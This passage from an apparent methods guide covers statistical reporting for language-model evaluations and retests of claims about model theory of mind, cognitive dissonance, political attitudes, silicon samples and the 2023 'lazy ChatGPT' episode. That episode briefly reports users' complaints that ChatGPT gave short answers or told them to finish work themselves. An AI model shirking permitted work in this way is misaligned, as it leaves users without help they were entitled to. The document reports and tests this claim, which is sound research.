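Worked examples need a different calculation, because researchers usually put the same examples in the same order before every item. The order then raises or lowers all the scores together, as a template does. If the standard deviation between orders is 2 points, a researcher needs four orders to reduce the standard error from ordering to 1 point. She can instead draw new examples in a new random order for each item, which requires no extra calls and averages over as many orders as there are items.

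## Reporting spreads and means

A researcher who tests a model with ten templates gets ten average scores, but a paper usually has room for only one or two numbers per model. She should choose which numbers to report based on how readers will use the model.

### What each summary answers

In this invented example, two models take the same test in ten templates. Model A scores 68, 69, 69, 70, 70, 70, 70, 71, 71 and 72%. Model B scores 58, 62, 66, 68, 70, 72, 73, 75, 77 and 79%.

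| Summary | Model A | Model B | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 70% | 70% | Typical performance |
| Standard deviation | 1.2 points | 6.6 points | Dependence on wording |
| Minimum | 68% | 58% | Performance for someone who must rely on the worst case |
| Maximum | 72% | 79% | Performance for someone who can tune the prompt |

A and B have the same mean score across templates, but A has the higher minimum and B has the higher maximum, so reporting only the means would hide the difference between them. A hospital whose staff will each phrase requests in their own way should prefer A, because B might do badly with some of those phrasings. A developer who will use one prompt a million times should prefer B and choose its best template.

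If the templates are random draws, an eleventh has a 1 in 11 chance of scoring below the lowest of the first ten. Model B could therefore score below its observed minimum of 58% on a new template, and anyone who depends on the worst case needs far more than ten templates.

Quantiles avoid some of this trouble. Polo and colleagues read the median as typical performance, the 95% quantile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5% quantile as what a user without that skill might get. Their PromptEval method could often estimate the median from 200 replies but usually needed more for the 5% and 95% quantiles. With only ten templates, the 5% quantile is little more than the minimum, so printing all ten scores is better. With dozens, a box plot of the kind Lior and colleagues recommend is easier to read.

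The idea of matching the summary to the user goes back to Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, who tested 20 models on 39 tasks with, for most tasks, more than a hundred paraphrased instructions. They proposed the maximum for developers building a particular application and the mean for companies presenting a new model. For platforms that offer many tasks, they combined the two:

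$$\text{CPS} = \text{Max} \times \big(1 - (\text{Max} - \text{Mean})\big)$$

The choice of summary statistic also changed the models' rankings. On a task about rhyming words, Falcon-7B and Vicuna-13B ranked first by their best template, with 74%, but averaged only 17% and 15% across templates. The combined score for Falcon is $0.74 \times 0.43$, or 0.32. This is not an accuracy that any user would experience, so a paper that reports the combined score should also report the maximum and mean.

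They also found that a benchmark's original instructions may not produce typical scores. In a smaller test of four OpenAI models, the models scored higher with those instructions than their estimated average across paraphrases in 72.5% of cases. For davinci, an early model, the advantage averaged 21 points.

### Why a range misleads

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) popularized reporting sensitivity as a range. They varied only formatting, such as colons, spaces, capital letters and option numbering, and defined a model's spread as its highest score minus its lowest. In a stereotype classification task, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%.

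Their tool, FormatSpread, searches for the best and worst formats without running every format on every item. It keeps a running estimate of each format's accuracy and of how uncertain that estimate is. At each step it draws a plausible accuracy for every format, picks the format with the highest draw, and tests it on a few more items. Promising formats therefore get most of the calls. Half the calls go to finding the best format and half to finding the worst. With 320 formats and 1,000 items, FormatSpread found the range to within 1 point using 51,200 calls instead of 320,000. Dividing the same number of calls evenly among the formats gave an error of up to 4 points.

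The search is efficient, but the range it estimates depends on how many formats the researcher tries. Every new template can widen the range and none can narrow it. If template averages follow a bell curve, the expected range is:

| Templates | Expected range in standard deviations | Expected range if the standard deviation is 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 5 points |
| 5 | 2.3 | 9 points |
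| 10 | 3.1 | 12 points |
| 20 | 3.7 | 15 points |
| 100 | 5.0 | 20 points |
| 320 | 5.8 | 23 points |

Two studies of the same model could thus report ranges of 12 and 20 points only because one used 10 templates and the other used 100. The standard deviation doesn't grow with the number of templates in this way, although an estimate from 10 templates is rough.

The problem appears in Sclar and colleagues' own results. The median range was 7.5 points for several open models over 10 formats and 17.1 points for LLaMA-2-70B over 320 formats, which makes the large model look more than twice as sensitive. Dividing by 3.1 and 5.8 gives similar standard deviations of about 2.4 and 2.9 points. This conversion is rough because, on some tasks, a few formats did far worse than a bell curve would predict. Sclar and colleagues called their ten-format figures a lower bound because they knew that more formats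 would widen the range. They expected the range to grow by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks if they tested 20 formats instead of 10.

Prompt format can change which model scores higher. When LLaMA-2-70B or LLaMA-2-13B led by at least 2 points in one format, the other led by at least 2 points in a second format 14% of the time. In 76% of those reversals, both results were statistically significant on 1,000 items. In those cases, a researcher who used only one of the formats would have had a small p-value and no sign that the other format gave the opposite result.

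### Spread that comes from the items

The interaction between items and templates adds false spread to any finite test, because some templates will happen to suit the items in it.

Suppose, as an invented example, that ten templates are equally good on average and the template-by-item interaction has a standard deviation of 25 points. On 100 items, each template's average is off by about $25/\sqrt{100} = 2.5$ points relative to the others. The expected range across the ten averages is $3.1 \times 2.5$, or about 8 points, even though no template is better than another. Greedy decoding reproduces this range exactly on every rerun, which makes it look like stronger evidence of a difference between templates than it is.

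The correction is to subtract the part of the variance that the interaction explains:

$$\hat\sigma_T^2 = s^2 - \frac{\hat\sigma_{IT}^2}{n}$$

Here $s^2$ is the observed variance of the template averages, $n$ is the number of items and $\hat\sigma_{IT}^2$ is the estimated interaction variance. If every item appears in every template, the researcher can compute $\hat\sigma_{IT}^2$ from the scores. She subtracts the item's average and the template's average from each score and adds back the overall average. She then sums the squared results and divides by $(m-1)(n-1)$, where $m$ is the number of templates.

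If the ten template averages have a standard deviation of 3 points, the corrected variance is $9 - 6.25 = 2.75$, so the estimated true standard deviation is about 1.7 points. This estimate is uncertain because ten equally good templates would produce an observed standard deviation of 3 points or more about one time in six. If the subtraction gives a negative number, she should report that the test could not distinguish the templates.

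When the researcher gives each template different items, the false spread is larger because some templates get easier items. The correction must also subtract the item variance, again divided by the number of items per template. With an item standard deviation of 40 points and 100 items per template, ten equally good templates would show a range of about 15 points.

False spread could explain much of a well-known result from Polo and colleagues, who ran 15 open models on MMLU with 100 templates. Within a single subject, accuracy varied across templates by an average range of about 10 points for most models. When accuracy was averaged over all 57 subjects, the ranges were much smaller. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, or roughly 250 per subject. If the template-by-question interaction has a standard deviation of 25 points, 100 equally good templates would show a range of about 8 points on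 250 questions and about 1 point on 14,000. Some templates may really suit some subjects, but an uncorrected range is not enough to show this.

Small tests also make the most dramatic examples less secure. Mizrahi and colleagues list pairs of nearly identical instructions with very different scores, many of them for the task of writing a word without a given letter. The scores on that task are all multiples of 1/26, which suggests one item per letter of the alphabet. Adding the word "using" to one instruction raised Falcon-7B's score from 12% to 35%, a net change of six letters. Replacing "contain" with "have" in another lowered its score from 81% to 19%, a net change of 16 letters, which is too many to attribute to the choice of items. But with about 240 templates and 26 items, the invented interaction would by itself produce a range of about 27 points.

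Later work also changed how researchers interpret these early figures. Hua and colleagues traced much of the reported sensitivity to strict scoring rules, which both studies used for at least some of their results. Sclar and colleagues' stereotype task fits that explanation. The version without colons scored higher when they compared the probabilities of the permitted answers, but the version with colons scored higher, 61.2% to 33.2%, when they checked whether the reply began with the right answer.

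A report that uses a judge model still needs to name the scoring method, because the choice of judge can affect the spread. In Hua and colleagues' ARC-Challenge results, Gemini 2.0 Flash had a standard deviation across templates of 2.0 points when it judged its own answers and 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini judged them. The choice of judge made little difference for the other six models.

### The bias from reporting the best prompt

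The best template's score on the items used to choose it is too high, because part of its lead is luck. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the expected overstatement. In this section's notation, with $s$ as the observed standard deviation of the template averages, it is

$$\text{overstatement} = \frac{\sigma_{IT}^2/n}{s}\,\kappa_m$$

where $\kappa_m$ is the expected maximum of $m$ draws from a standard bell curve, about 1.5 for 10 templates and 2.5 for 100.

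In the example with an observed standard deviation of 3 points, the best of ten templates scores about 4.6 points above the average, but only 1.4 of those points are real and the other 3.2 are luck. With 1,000 items instead of 100, the best template would lead by 2.8 points, of which 2.3 would be real. More items therefore reduce the exaggeration and help the researcher choose a better template.

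Hu and Tang measured the bias in systems that improve their own prompts. Qwen models rewrote their instructions over many rounds and kept a new version if it scored better on a small set of items. When that set had 16 items, the final score exceeded accuracy on 600 unused items by 13 to 20 points. With 256 items, the excess was 1 to 5 points. With 16 items, two widely used prompt optimizers overstated their gains, GEPA by as much as 26 points and MIPROv2 by as much as 7.

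Mizrahi and colleagues advise checking the chosen prompt on new items. Hu and Tang found that rescoring the original and final instructions on 64 new items removed the average bias. A single estimate was still off by about 6 points, so the new set needs to be large enough to detect the gain the researcher is looking for.

Selection also biases comparisons between systems. If a researcher tunes the prompt for her own method but runs the rival with its default wording, only her method's score is the best of several. Sclar and colleagues accept that someone building a product may settle on one format that works, but they ask researchers to test the baseline in several formats.

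Leaderboards select among models in the same way. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, studied SWE-bench Verified, where 173 models had attempted 500 programming tasks and two tied for first place with 79.2%. They repeatedly drew 268 tasks at random with replacement, ranked the models again, and measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on all 500 tasks. After scaling the excess to 500 tasks, they estimated that the leaders' score was 0.9 points too high. The leaderboard's record rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. A researcher could apply the same procedure to templates if she ran every template on the same items.

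### A results table and what to disclose

Suppose the geography researcher runs 400 items in ten templates, with and without "Check your answer before replying". A compact table of her invented results could look like this:

| Condition | Mean (95% interval) | Standard deviation across templates: observed (corrected) | Lowest and highest template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% (61 to 71) | 4.2 (4.0) points | 59%, 72% |
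| With the sentence | 69% (64 to 74) | 4.0 (3.8) points | 62%, 75% |
| Gain | +3.0 points (0.3 to 5.7) | 2.8 (2.0) points | −2, +7 points |

The gain needs its own row because its paired interval excludes zero, even though the intervals for the two conditions overlap heavily. Wang points out that one error bar per model cannot serve every comparison, since the difference between two similar models is much less noisy than the difference between either one and a third. The last row also shows a mean gain of 3 points with a corrected standard deviation of 2, which implies that the sentence would lower accuracy in roughly one template out of 15.

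Authors should also state in the caption that the standard deviation across templates leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of items, which the 95% intervals here include.

Official guidance is still developing. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the institute sought comments until 31 March 2026 on draft practices for language model benchmarks. Several fields have produced their own checklists. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026) sets a minimum standard for software engineering, and *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) does similar work for social scientists. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) shows what a completed form looks like, using the 14 core items of a checklist called GUIDE-LLM. For an experiment with greedy decoding, readers need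 at least the following:

- The decoding settings, including the reasoning effort, and any evidence that the server applied the temperature requested.
- The exact model version and provider, and any changes to the model, such as fine-tuning or compression to fewer bits.
- The date and time of the runs.
- The number of items, where they came from, and the target population they represent.
- The full text of every template, including rejected ones, with an account of how the researcher established that they were equivalent. Kishore asks for this account as well as the wordings.
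- The orderings of options and examples, and whether the researcher drew them at random, balanced them or ran them all.
- The number of repeat runs and the share of items whose score changed between them.
- The scoring method, with the judge's model version and prompt if a model did the scoring.
- The unit of analysis: items, clusters of items or templates.
- The level of the interval, the method behind it, and which sources of variation it covers.

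The interval cannot include uncertainty from choices that stay fixed throughout the experiment, such as the temperature and the scoring method. Messing recommends rerunning the analysis with reasonable alternatives to these choices and reporting those results beside the main estimate (*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*).

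## Retested claims about model minds and attitudes

Researchers have used small sets of prompts to argue that language models understand other people's beliefs, change their opinions to fit their own behaviour, and hold political and cultural values. When a retest of such a claim gives a different result, there are four possible reasons:

- The original experiment had too few observations, so its result was partly luck.
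- Its prompts were too narrow a sample. The result was correct for those prompts but not for others that the claim covers.
- Its design was biased, so it could have given the same result even if the claim were false.
- The model has changed since the original experiment.

Low power in the strict sense means having too few observations, and more replies of the same kind will fix it. If the prompts are too narrow or the design is biased, more replies only make the researcher more certain of a misleading result.

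### Theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people know, believe and want. Psychologists test it in children with false-belief tasks. In the unexpected contents task, Sam finds a closed bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and reads the label, and the child predicts what Sam thinks is inside. In the unexpected transfer task, someone moves an object while its owner is away, and the child predicts where the owner will look for it.

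*Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (Kosinski, 2023) tested several models on 40 such tasks. Davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 from January 2022, solved 70% of them, about as many as six-year-olds do. But every story contained a false belief, so a model that always named what was on the label would have answered every question about Sam's beliefs correctly without considering what Sam could know.

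Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed two stories to remove the false belief. He wrote four versions of each and asked GPT-3.5 two questions about belief for each version. In one story, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". He made the bag transparent, made Sam unable to read, had a trusted friend tell Sam what was inside, or had Sam fill the bag and write the label herself. GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a probability of 87% to 98% as Sam's belief. Across both stories, its most probable answer was wrong for 15 of the 16 questions.

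The one correct answer depended on the prompt's spacing. After the story with the transparent bag, GPT-3.5 completed "She loves eating" with "popcorn" rather than "chocolate", by 58% to 36%. In an earlier version of the paper, Ullman had reported the opposite, with "chocolate" ahead by 53% to 39%, because his prompt contained an accidental double space.

Ullman did not report every change he tried, so 15 out of 16 is not an estimate of how often GPT-3.5 fails. He argues that he does not need an estimate, because a machine that answers 100 simple multiplications correctly but fails on 213 × 261 has not learned to multiply, and averaging the failure with the successes would hide this. That is a good argument against a claim of general ability.

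Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, measured this more systematically. They wrote variations on Kosinski's 40 stories, using Ullman's changes and adding stories in which the label was correct, for a total of 183 questions. They ran the test at temperature zero as multiple choice. On the original unexpected transfer stories, GPT-4 answered 97.5% of the belief questions correctly. On some of the changed ones it did worse than the much older davinci-002:

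| Change to the story | davinci-002 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The question is about a different person | 93.8% | 68.8% |
| The object is on the containers instead of in them | 71.4% | 0% |
| The containers are transparent | 66.7% | 0% |

These percentages come from few questions. For example, a model would score 93.8% with 15 correct answers out of 16, and 68.8% with 11. Luck still cannot explain the zeros, because even if GPT-4 had failed on only seven independent stories, the Wilson interval for its accuracy would extend only to 35%.

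Shapira and colleagues also regenerated the replies several times, got similar results and concluded that the models were confident in their answers. Repetition at temperature zero cannot show confidence, because greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, however low its probability. Ullman's probabilities are better evidence of confidence.

### Kosinski's controls

Kosinski responded by rebuilding the test in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*. Each task has one false-belief story and three controls in which the character knows the truth: Sam looks inside the bag, the label is correct, or a cousin tells Sam what the bag contains. He also reversed all four stories by swapping the popcorn and the chocolate. Each of the eight versions has one prompt about the facts and one about the character's belief, so each task has 16 prompts and the 40 tasks have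 640. A model solves a task only if it answers all 16 prompts correctly.

He ran the prompts at temperature zero and noticed minimal variation between replies. For an example task, he also sampled 1,000 completions of each prompt at temperature 1. In the version where Sam had looked inside the bag, GPT-4 completed her report to a friend with the correct answer, "popcorn", 88.5% of the time and with "chocolate" 11.5% of the time. Greedy decoding would have produced only "popcorn".

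The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks. Kosinski again compares this to the performance of six-year-olds. Davinci-003 and GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 20%. He acknowledges that the revisions lowered the scores but still concludes that theory of mind may have emerged as a by-product of learning language.

The scores fell partly because the scoring rule became stricter. Shapira and colleagues measured an accuracy of 87% for davinci-003 on Kosinski's original questions, and the same model later solved 20% of the tasks. A model that answers each prompt correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, would solve only $0.9^{16}$, or 19%, of the tasks, because each task requires 16 correct answers. The rule also makes guessing almost useless, since a model that chose between two answers at random would solve an average of one task in 65,536.

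The original experiment failed because its design was biased and its stories all followed the same pattern. Sample size was not the main problem. With 40 tasks, the Wilson interval runs from 60% to 86% for GPT-4 and from about 10% to 35% for davinci-003, so the difference between the models is clear. A change in the model cannot explain the fall in davinci-003's score, but it could explain some of the disagreement about GPT-4, because Shapira and colleagues tested the March 2023 version.

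Low power is a fairer criticism of another claim from the same period. Bubeck and colleagues wrote that GPT-4 has "a very advanced level of theory of mind", but Shapira and colleagues point out that this claim was based on ten examples. Even if GPT-4 had answered all ten correctly, the Wilson interval would run from 72% to 100%.

### What a failed belief task means

Kosinski's controls leave out one of Ullman's most effective changes to the popcorn story. In the controls, Sam looks inside the bag, whereas Ullman specifies only that the bag is transparent. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, altered the transparent-bag story step by step to find where models go wrong. They concluded that models often fail to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise its contents. A model could therefore give the wrong answer about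 Sam because it misunderstands transparent bags, even if it can reason about beliefs.

This weakens Shapira and colleagues' rule that a model which fails even one theory-of-mind task lacks the ability in general. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* similarly distinguishes competence from performance, suggesting that GPT models may be able to make inferences about other minds but do not make them spontaneously when a situation is uncertain.

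Passing a theory-of-mind test is as hard to interpret as failing one. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter about Kosinski's study, that models may have learned the pattern of the tasks from their training. They recommend testing stories with a radically different structure, not just new names and objects. In sampling terms, this would widen the target population from stories like those already tested to situations in which someone's beliefs matter.

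Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, looked inside language models, mainly Qwen2.5-14B, an open model that solves false-belief tasks. They found parts of the network that track when a representation differs from the current state of the world. These parts respond the same way to stories about photographs that no longer match reality, which involve nobody's beliefs. The result suggests that the model's success comes at least partly from a general ability to detect mismatches, though it leaves open whether the model also has a mechanism specific to beliefs.

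### Cognitive dissonance in GPT-4o

People who write an essay against their own opinion often shift towards the essay's position, especially if they feel that they chose to write it. The best-known explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's beliefs. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) reported in *Kernels of Selfhood*, published in *PNAS*, that GPT-4o shows the same pattern. They suggested that the model has developed "some functional analog to the human sense of self".

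The experiments used ChatGPT's web interface, where users cannot set the temperature. Each chat in the first experiment opened with one of three prompts, which asked for a positive essay about Vladimir Putin, a negative one, or an essay about the normal distribution. GPT-4o was then told to ignore that task and rate Putin on four seven-point scales. With 50 chats for each prompt, the average rating was 3.8 standard deviations higher after a positive essay than after a negative one.

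The second experiment had six opening prompts and 900 chats. Half the prompts told GPT-4o that it could choose which essay to write, while mentioning that one kind would be more useful. The other half ordered it to write a particular essay. The table gives the average ratings of Putin in standard deviations:

| Essay | Ordered to write it | Offered a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Positive about Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
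| Normal distribution | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Negative about Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The choice wording raised ratings by about 0.1 even when the essay was unrelated to Putin. After adjustment for this increase, choice strengthened the effect of the positive essay by 0.29 standard deviations (p < 0.001) and that of the negative essay by 0.27 (p < 0.005).

These experiments had enough chats. With 50 per condition, the minimum detectable effect is about 0.56 standard deviations at 80% power, and each essay in the first experiment moved the ratings by at least 1.8 relative to the unrelated essay. In pilot studies, GPT-4o's ratings had differed from day to day and from account to account, so Lehr and colleagues always ran one chat from every condition on the same day and account.

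However, each condition had only one opening prompt. In the "choice" condition, the researchers told GPT-4o that it could "freely choose" and that they needed more essays of one kind. In the "no choice" condition, they told it that it "must" write the essay and added a sentence beginning "I insist". The two prompts differ in choice, but also in politeness and in how often they mention the opposite view. Treating the result as an effect of choice in general commits the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. To establish a general effect by counting the pairs of wordings that show it, the researchers would need at least six pairs, all with effects in the same direction.

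Lehr and colleagues tested one alternative explanation, that GPT-4o wrote more persuasive essays when it had a choice. They had Claude 3.5 rate the 600 essays about Putin for quality and positivity, and the effect of choice hardly changed when they adjusted for these ratings. The wording of the opening prompt could still directly affect how GPT-4o rates Putin, because the prompt remains in the conversation.

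The choice effect is also an interaction, meaning the size of one effect depends on another condition. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) describes work by Cui and colleagues in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects from dozens of published psychology experiments, but only 46% to 63% of the interactions. A single interaction in GPT-4o is therefore weaker evidence that the model generally resembles people than a main effect would be.

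### The commentary and the reply

*Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* (Cummins, Elson and Hussey, 2025) reports three repetitions of the first experiment, with a new condition in which the user supplied the essay instead of asking GPT-4o to write it. One repetition used the chat interface and another used the API (the interface for programs). In the third, the researchers put the whole conversation into a single text and labelled the essay as the model's or the user's.

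GPT-4o's ratings moved towards the essay's position in every condition, including those where it read an essay someone else had written. The original effect therefore replicated, but the retest removed the reason to call it dissonance, since people feel dissonance because of what they themselves have done. The original design could not test for this because it had no condition with another author.

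Cummins and colleagues did not vary choice in their retest. This weakens it, because Lehr and colleagues had already accepted that text earlier in a conversation could explain their first experiment, and had run the second for that reason. Cummins and colleagues respond to the choice result by arguing that any wording in a prompt can change a model's output, often unexpectedly, so sensitivity to "freely choose" does not require a self.

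Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Cummins et al*, object that they claimed only that GPT-4o mimics dissonance, not that it is sentient. They offer further data that they say invalidate the commentary's evidence. The two sides agree that the essay changes the ratings but disagree about whether choice has a separate effect. An experiment with many ways of offering and withholding choice would test this better than more chats with the same six prompts.

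### Political attitudes and cultural values

The Political Compass Test is an online questionnaire that places people on a left–right scale and an authoritarian–libertarian scale. It has 62 statements and four levels of agreement, with no neutral option. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) reviewed studies that had given the test to language models and found that most had forced the model to pick one of the four answers. Models gave substantively different answers when they were not forced to choose. Their answers also changed when the researchers forced the choice in a different way, paraphrased the question, or let the models reply in their own words.

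Forcing a model to answer biases a test of whether it has a political position, because even a model without one will end up somewhere on the chart. Using one wording also samples prompts too narrowly. Running the same 62 statements more times would solve neither problem.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found similar problems in tests of whether a model's values resemble those of a particular culture. The results changed with the presentation format, a model's agreement with a culture on some issues did not predict its agreement on others, and instructions to adopt a cultural perspective had erratic effects. Rewording a few survey questions would not have revealed the second problem, because it concerns which questions are chosen.

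Neither paper rules out political or cultural tendencies in models. A model might lean the same way in most formats even though its answers to individual questions vary. To measure such a lean, a researcher would have to average over statements, wordings and answer formats, including the order of the options, and report how much the result varies among them.

Stable answers can also be a bad sign. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models to simulate human data* (Cummins, 2025) describes two studies of moral judgement with opposite implications. Dillion and colleagues found a correlation above 0.90 between model and human ratings. Schröder and colleagues then made small wording changes that altered the meaning of moral scenarios. People changed their ratings accordingly, but the models gave almost the same ratings as before. The original scenarios were too narrow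 a sample to distinguish a model that follows the meaning from one that responds to familiar text.

### How many defensible settings there are

Cummins's own experiments concern "silicon samples", in which a language model answers survey questions in place of people. A researcher creating such a sample has to choose a model, a temperature or reasoning effort, how much to tell the model about each person, and whether to ask the questions together or separately. Cummins tried nine models with two or four settings each, three amounts of personal information and three ways of presenting the questions. He considers all 252 resulting combinations defensible in principle.

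He used each combination to simulate the same 85 people, who had answered questions about whether the world is just and about their gut feelings towards Black and white Americans. The correlation between the two attitudes was 0.26 among the real people, but ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 among the simulated people, depending on the combination. The average over all the usable combinations was 0.21, so a researcher who averaged many of them would have come close to the human figure. A researcher who used only one could have reported a negative correlation or a much stronger positive one.

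Small changes altered the conclusion. When GPT-3.5 received detailed personal information and one question per prompt, the correlation was 0.17 at temperature 0, 0.00 at 0.5, 0.24 at 1 and −0.18 at 1.5.

Greedy decoding did not reduce the disagreement. The 31 usable combinations at temperature zero covered the same range, −0.40 to 0.78, with a standard deviation of 0.37, whereas the usual formula gives a standard error of about 0.1 for a correlation based on 85 people. Cummins also had to exclude combinations in which all 85 simulated people got the same score. Identical scores occurred mainly at temperature zero when the prompts contained no personal information and were therefore the same for every simulated person.

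The comparison with real people does suffer from too few observations. When Cummins split the 85 people into random halves, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24, almost as much as the simulated correlations differed from the human ones (0.26). With so few people, which of the 252 settings comes out best is mostly luck. When Cummins chose the best setting on one half and tested it on the other, its correlation nearly matched the human value on the first half (0.169 against 0.165) but not on the second (−0.02 against 0.36).

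### A retest of simulated voters

Cummins then retested part of an influential 2023 paper by Argyle and colleagues. They had given GPT-3 most of an American survey respondent's answers from 2016, including those on religion, party and vote, and asked it to predict the missing one. They repeated this for about 2,400 people and 11 items. For every pair of items, they calculated Cramér's V, which measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how strongly two categorical variables are associated. The associations in the simulated data correlated at 0.72 with those in the human data. Argyle and colleagues took this as evidence that the model reproduces relationships among real attitudes.

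Cummins used the first 500 respondents and 66 combinations of model, setting, prompt style and background information. Thirteen combinations gave too few usable answers, in some cases because the model refused to guess a person's race, gender or age. Among the other 53, the correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. When he left out race, gender and age, all 66 combinations were usable and the range widened to between 0.01 and 0.86.

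The original result lies within the range, so the retest does not refute it. But the retest does show that one model and one kind of prompt were not enough to conclude that "language models reproduce the structure of human attitudes". Part of the difference also comes from the change of model, because the retest did not include GPT-3. On another measure, the average error in Cramér's V, the original result was 0.05, while the 53 combinations ranged from 0.08 to 0.19.

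As with templates, the range across many settings exaggerates the typical disagreement, and some of these settings were unusual. Few researchers would choose a temperature of 1.5, which sometimes produced nonsense. But the best of the 53 combinations used that temperature with GPT-3.5, and the worst used temperature zero with Llama 3.3, so a researcher could not have found the good settings by common sense. With 500 people, choosing a combination on one half of the data did work, since the best one had a correlation of 0.88 on that half and 0.80 on the other.

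Cummins recommends that researchers decide in advance what the simulated data should match, try a range of plausible settings, and publish the result for each. If they select a setting, they should test it on people whose answers they did not use to select it.

### Retests in 2026

Some researchers have begun to retest their own conclusions before publishing them. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) ranked eight model variants by how consistently they identified the structure of a prompt, then tested whether the ranking and other findings held up under resampling and reasonable changes to the analysis. Four other results depended on undocumented analysis choices, such as how long to wait before counting a slow model as unavailable. The paper warns that readers of an evaluation with tens of prompts and a handful of models remember the ranking, which is "the part the sample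 size supports least".

A claim in *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) held up better. The researchers asked language models who had written particular academic papers, and found that the models invented authors more often for papers with few citations. To test whether this depended on the prompt, the researchers repeated the task with several wordings on 1,004 papers from eight disciplines and 13 citation levels. They changed only the prompt text, so random decoding could not be mistaken for an effect of wording. The link with citations did not change significantly from the original prompt on any measure of invention, and the average of each measure moved by at most 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1.

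The same researchers made and checked the claim, and reworded requests for a paper's authors are a fairly narrow set of prompts. But the design avoided the main weaknesses of the other cases. The sample was about a thousand different papers, not repeated runs of a few prompts. It included both famous and obscure work, so a model that always invented authors, or never did, could not have produced the result. The claim also concerned differences between papers under the same wording, so a wording that made the model invent more authors for all papers alike would have raised the average without creating a link with citations.

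## Retested claims about prompt tricks and model decline

Popular claims that a prompt trick improves a chatbot's answers, or that a chatbot has become worse, can fail for the same four reasons as claims about attitudes: too few observations, narrow prompts, a biased design or a changed model. A few of these claims reached millions of readers before anyone tested them on a second prompt.

### The winter break experiment

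In late 2023 many users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy, giving short answers or telling them to finish the work themselves. OpenAI replied on 8 December that it had not updated the model since 11 November (post reproduced in Science Times, 2023). Some users guessed that the model had learned from its training text that people slow down in December, an idea that became known as the winter break hypothesis.

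Rob Lynch, head of product at the legal data company UniCourt, tested the idea on GPT-4 Turbo. He wrote one system prompt that gave the month as May and another that gave it as December, then sent the same coding task 477 times with each. In a post of 11 December, quoted on Simon Willison's blog, he reported a mean length of 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December, with a t-test p-value below $2.28 \times 10^{-7}$.

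News reports soon garbled the experiment. Lynch's post gives no unit for the lengths, but Ximalaya Technology Team's *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?* says they were in characters. Saleem reports them as tokens in *A Statistically Significant Test Proves That OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo is Particularly Lazy*, which is impossible because GPT-4 Turbo could write at most 4,096 tokens per reply. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* was more careful and called the hypothesis "not proven". It also quoted the technology site Ars Technica's view that the mere possibility showed how weird language models had become.

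The p-value and the sample size are enough to work out how large the effect was. For two groups of $n$ replies each, the t-statistic is

$$t = d\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}}$$

where $d$ is the difference between the means divided by the standard deviation of single replies. A p-value of $2.28 \times 10^{-7}$ corresponds to a $t$ of about 5.2, so $d = 5.2 \times \sqrt{2/477}$, or 0.34. The 95% interval for $d$ runs from 0.21 to 0.47. If lengths followed a bell curve, a random May reply would be longer than a random December reply about 59% of the time.

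Lynch's post does not state the decoding setting, but the same arithmetic suggests that he was probably sampling, perhaps at the default temperature. The means differ by 212 characters, so the standard deviation among replies to one prompt was about 630 characters. Truly deterministic greedy decoding would have produced 477 identical replies to the May prompt and 477 to the December prompt, with a standard deviation of zero. If Lynch was sampling, his repeat runs were useful because they measured the average length of the replies to these two prompts.

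### Arawjo's retests

Ian Arawjo, a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, posted the next day that he still could not reproduce the result "at N=240". He did not specify in the post whether he collected 240 replies per month or in total. Lynch had used "N" for the number per month, so Arawjo may have done the same. Ximalaya Technology Team also describes a smaller retest by an unnamed user, possibly Arawjo, with 80 replies per month and a p-value of about 0.089.

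The standard power calculation shows how likely each retest was to find a significant difference:

| Replies per month | Power if the true $d$ is 0.34 | Power if the true $d$ is 0.21 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 56% | 26% |
| 120 (240 in total) | 74% | 37% |
| 240 | 96% | 63% |

The smallest retest had little more than an even chance of detecting the effect that Lynch measured. Its p-value corresponds to a $d$ of about 0.27, so if the December replies were again shorter, the retest came close to reproducing his result. The larger retest is better evidence against Lynch's result if Arawjo collected 240 replies per month. With that sample, he would have missed an effect of 0.34 only 4% of the time, but he would have missed an effect at the lower end of Lynch's interval 37% of the time. The retests therefore suggest that Lynch may have overestimated the effect, but they do not show that it was zero.

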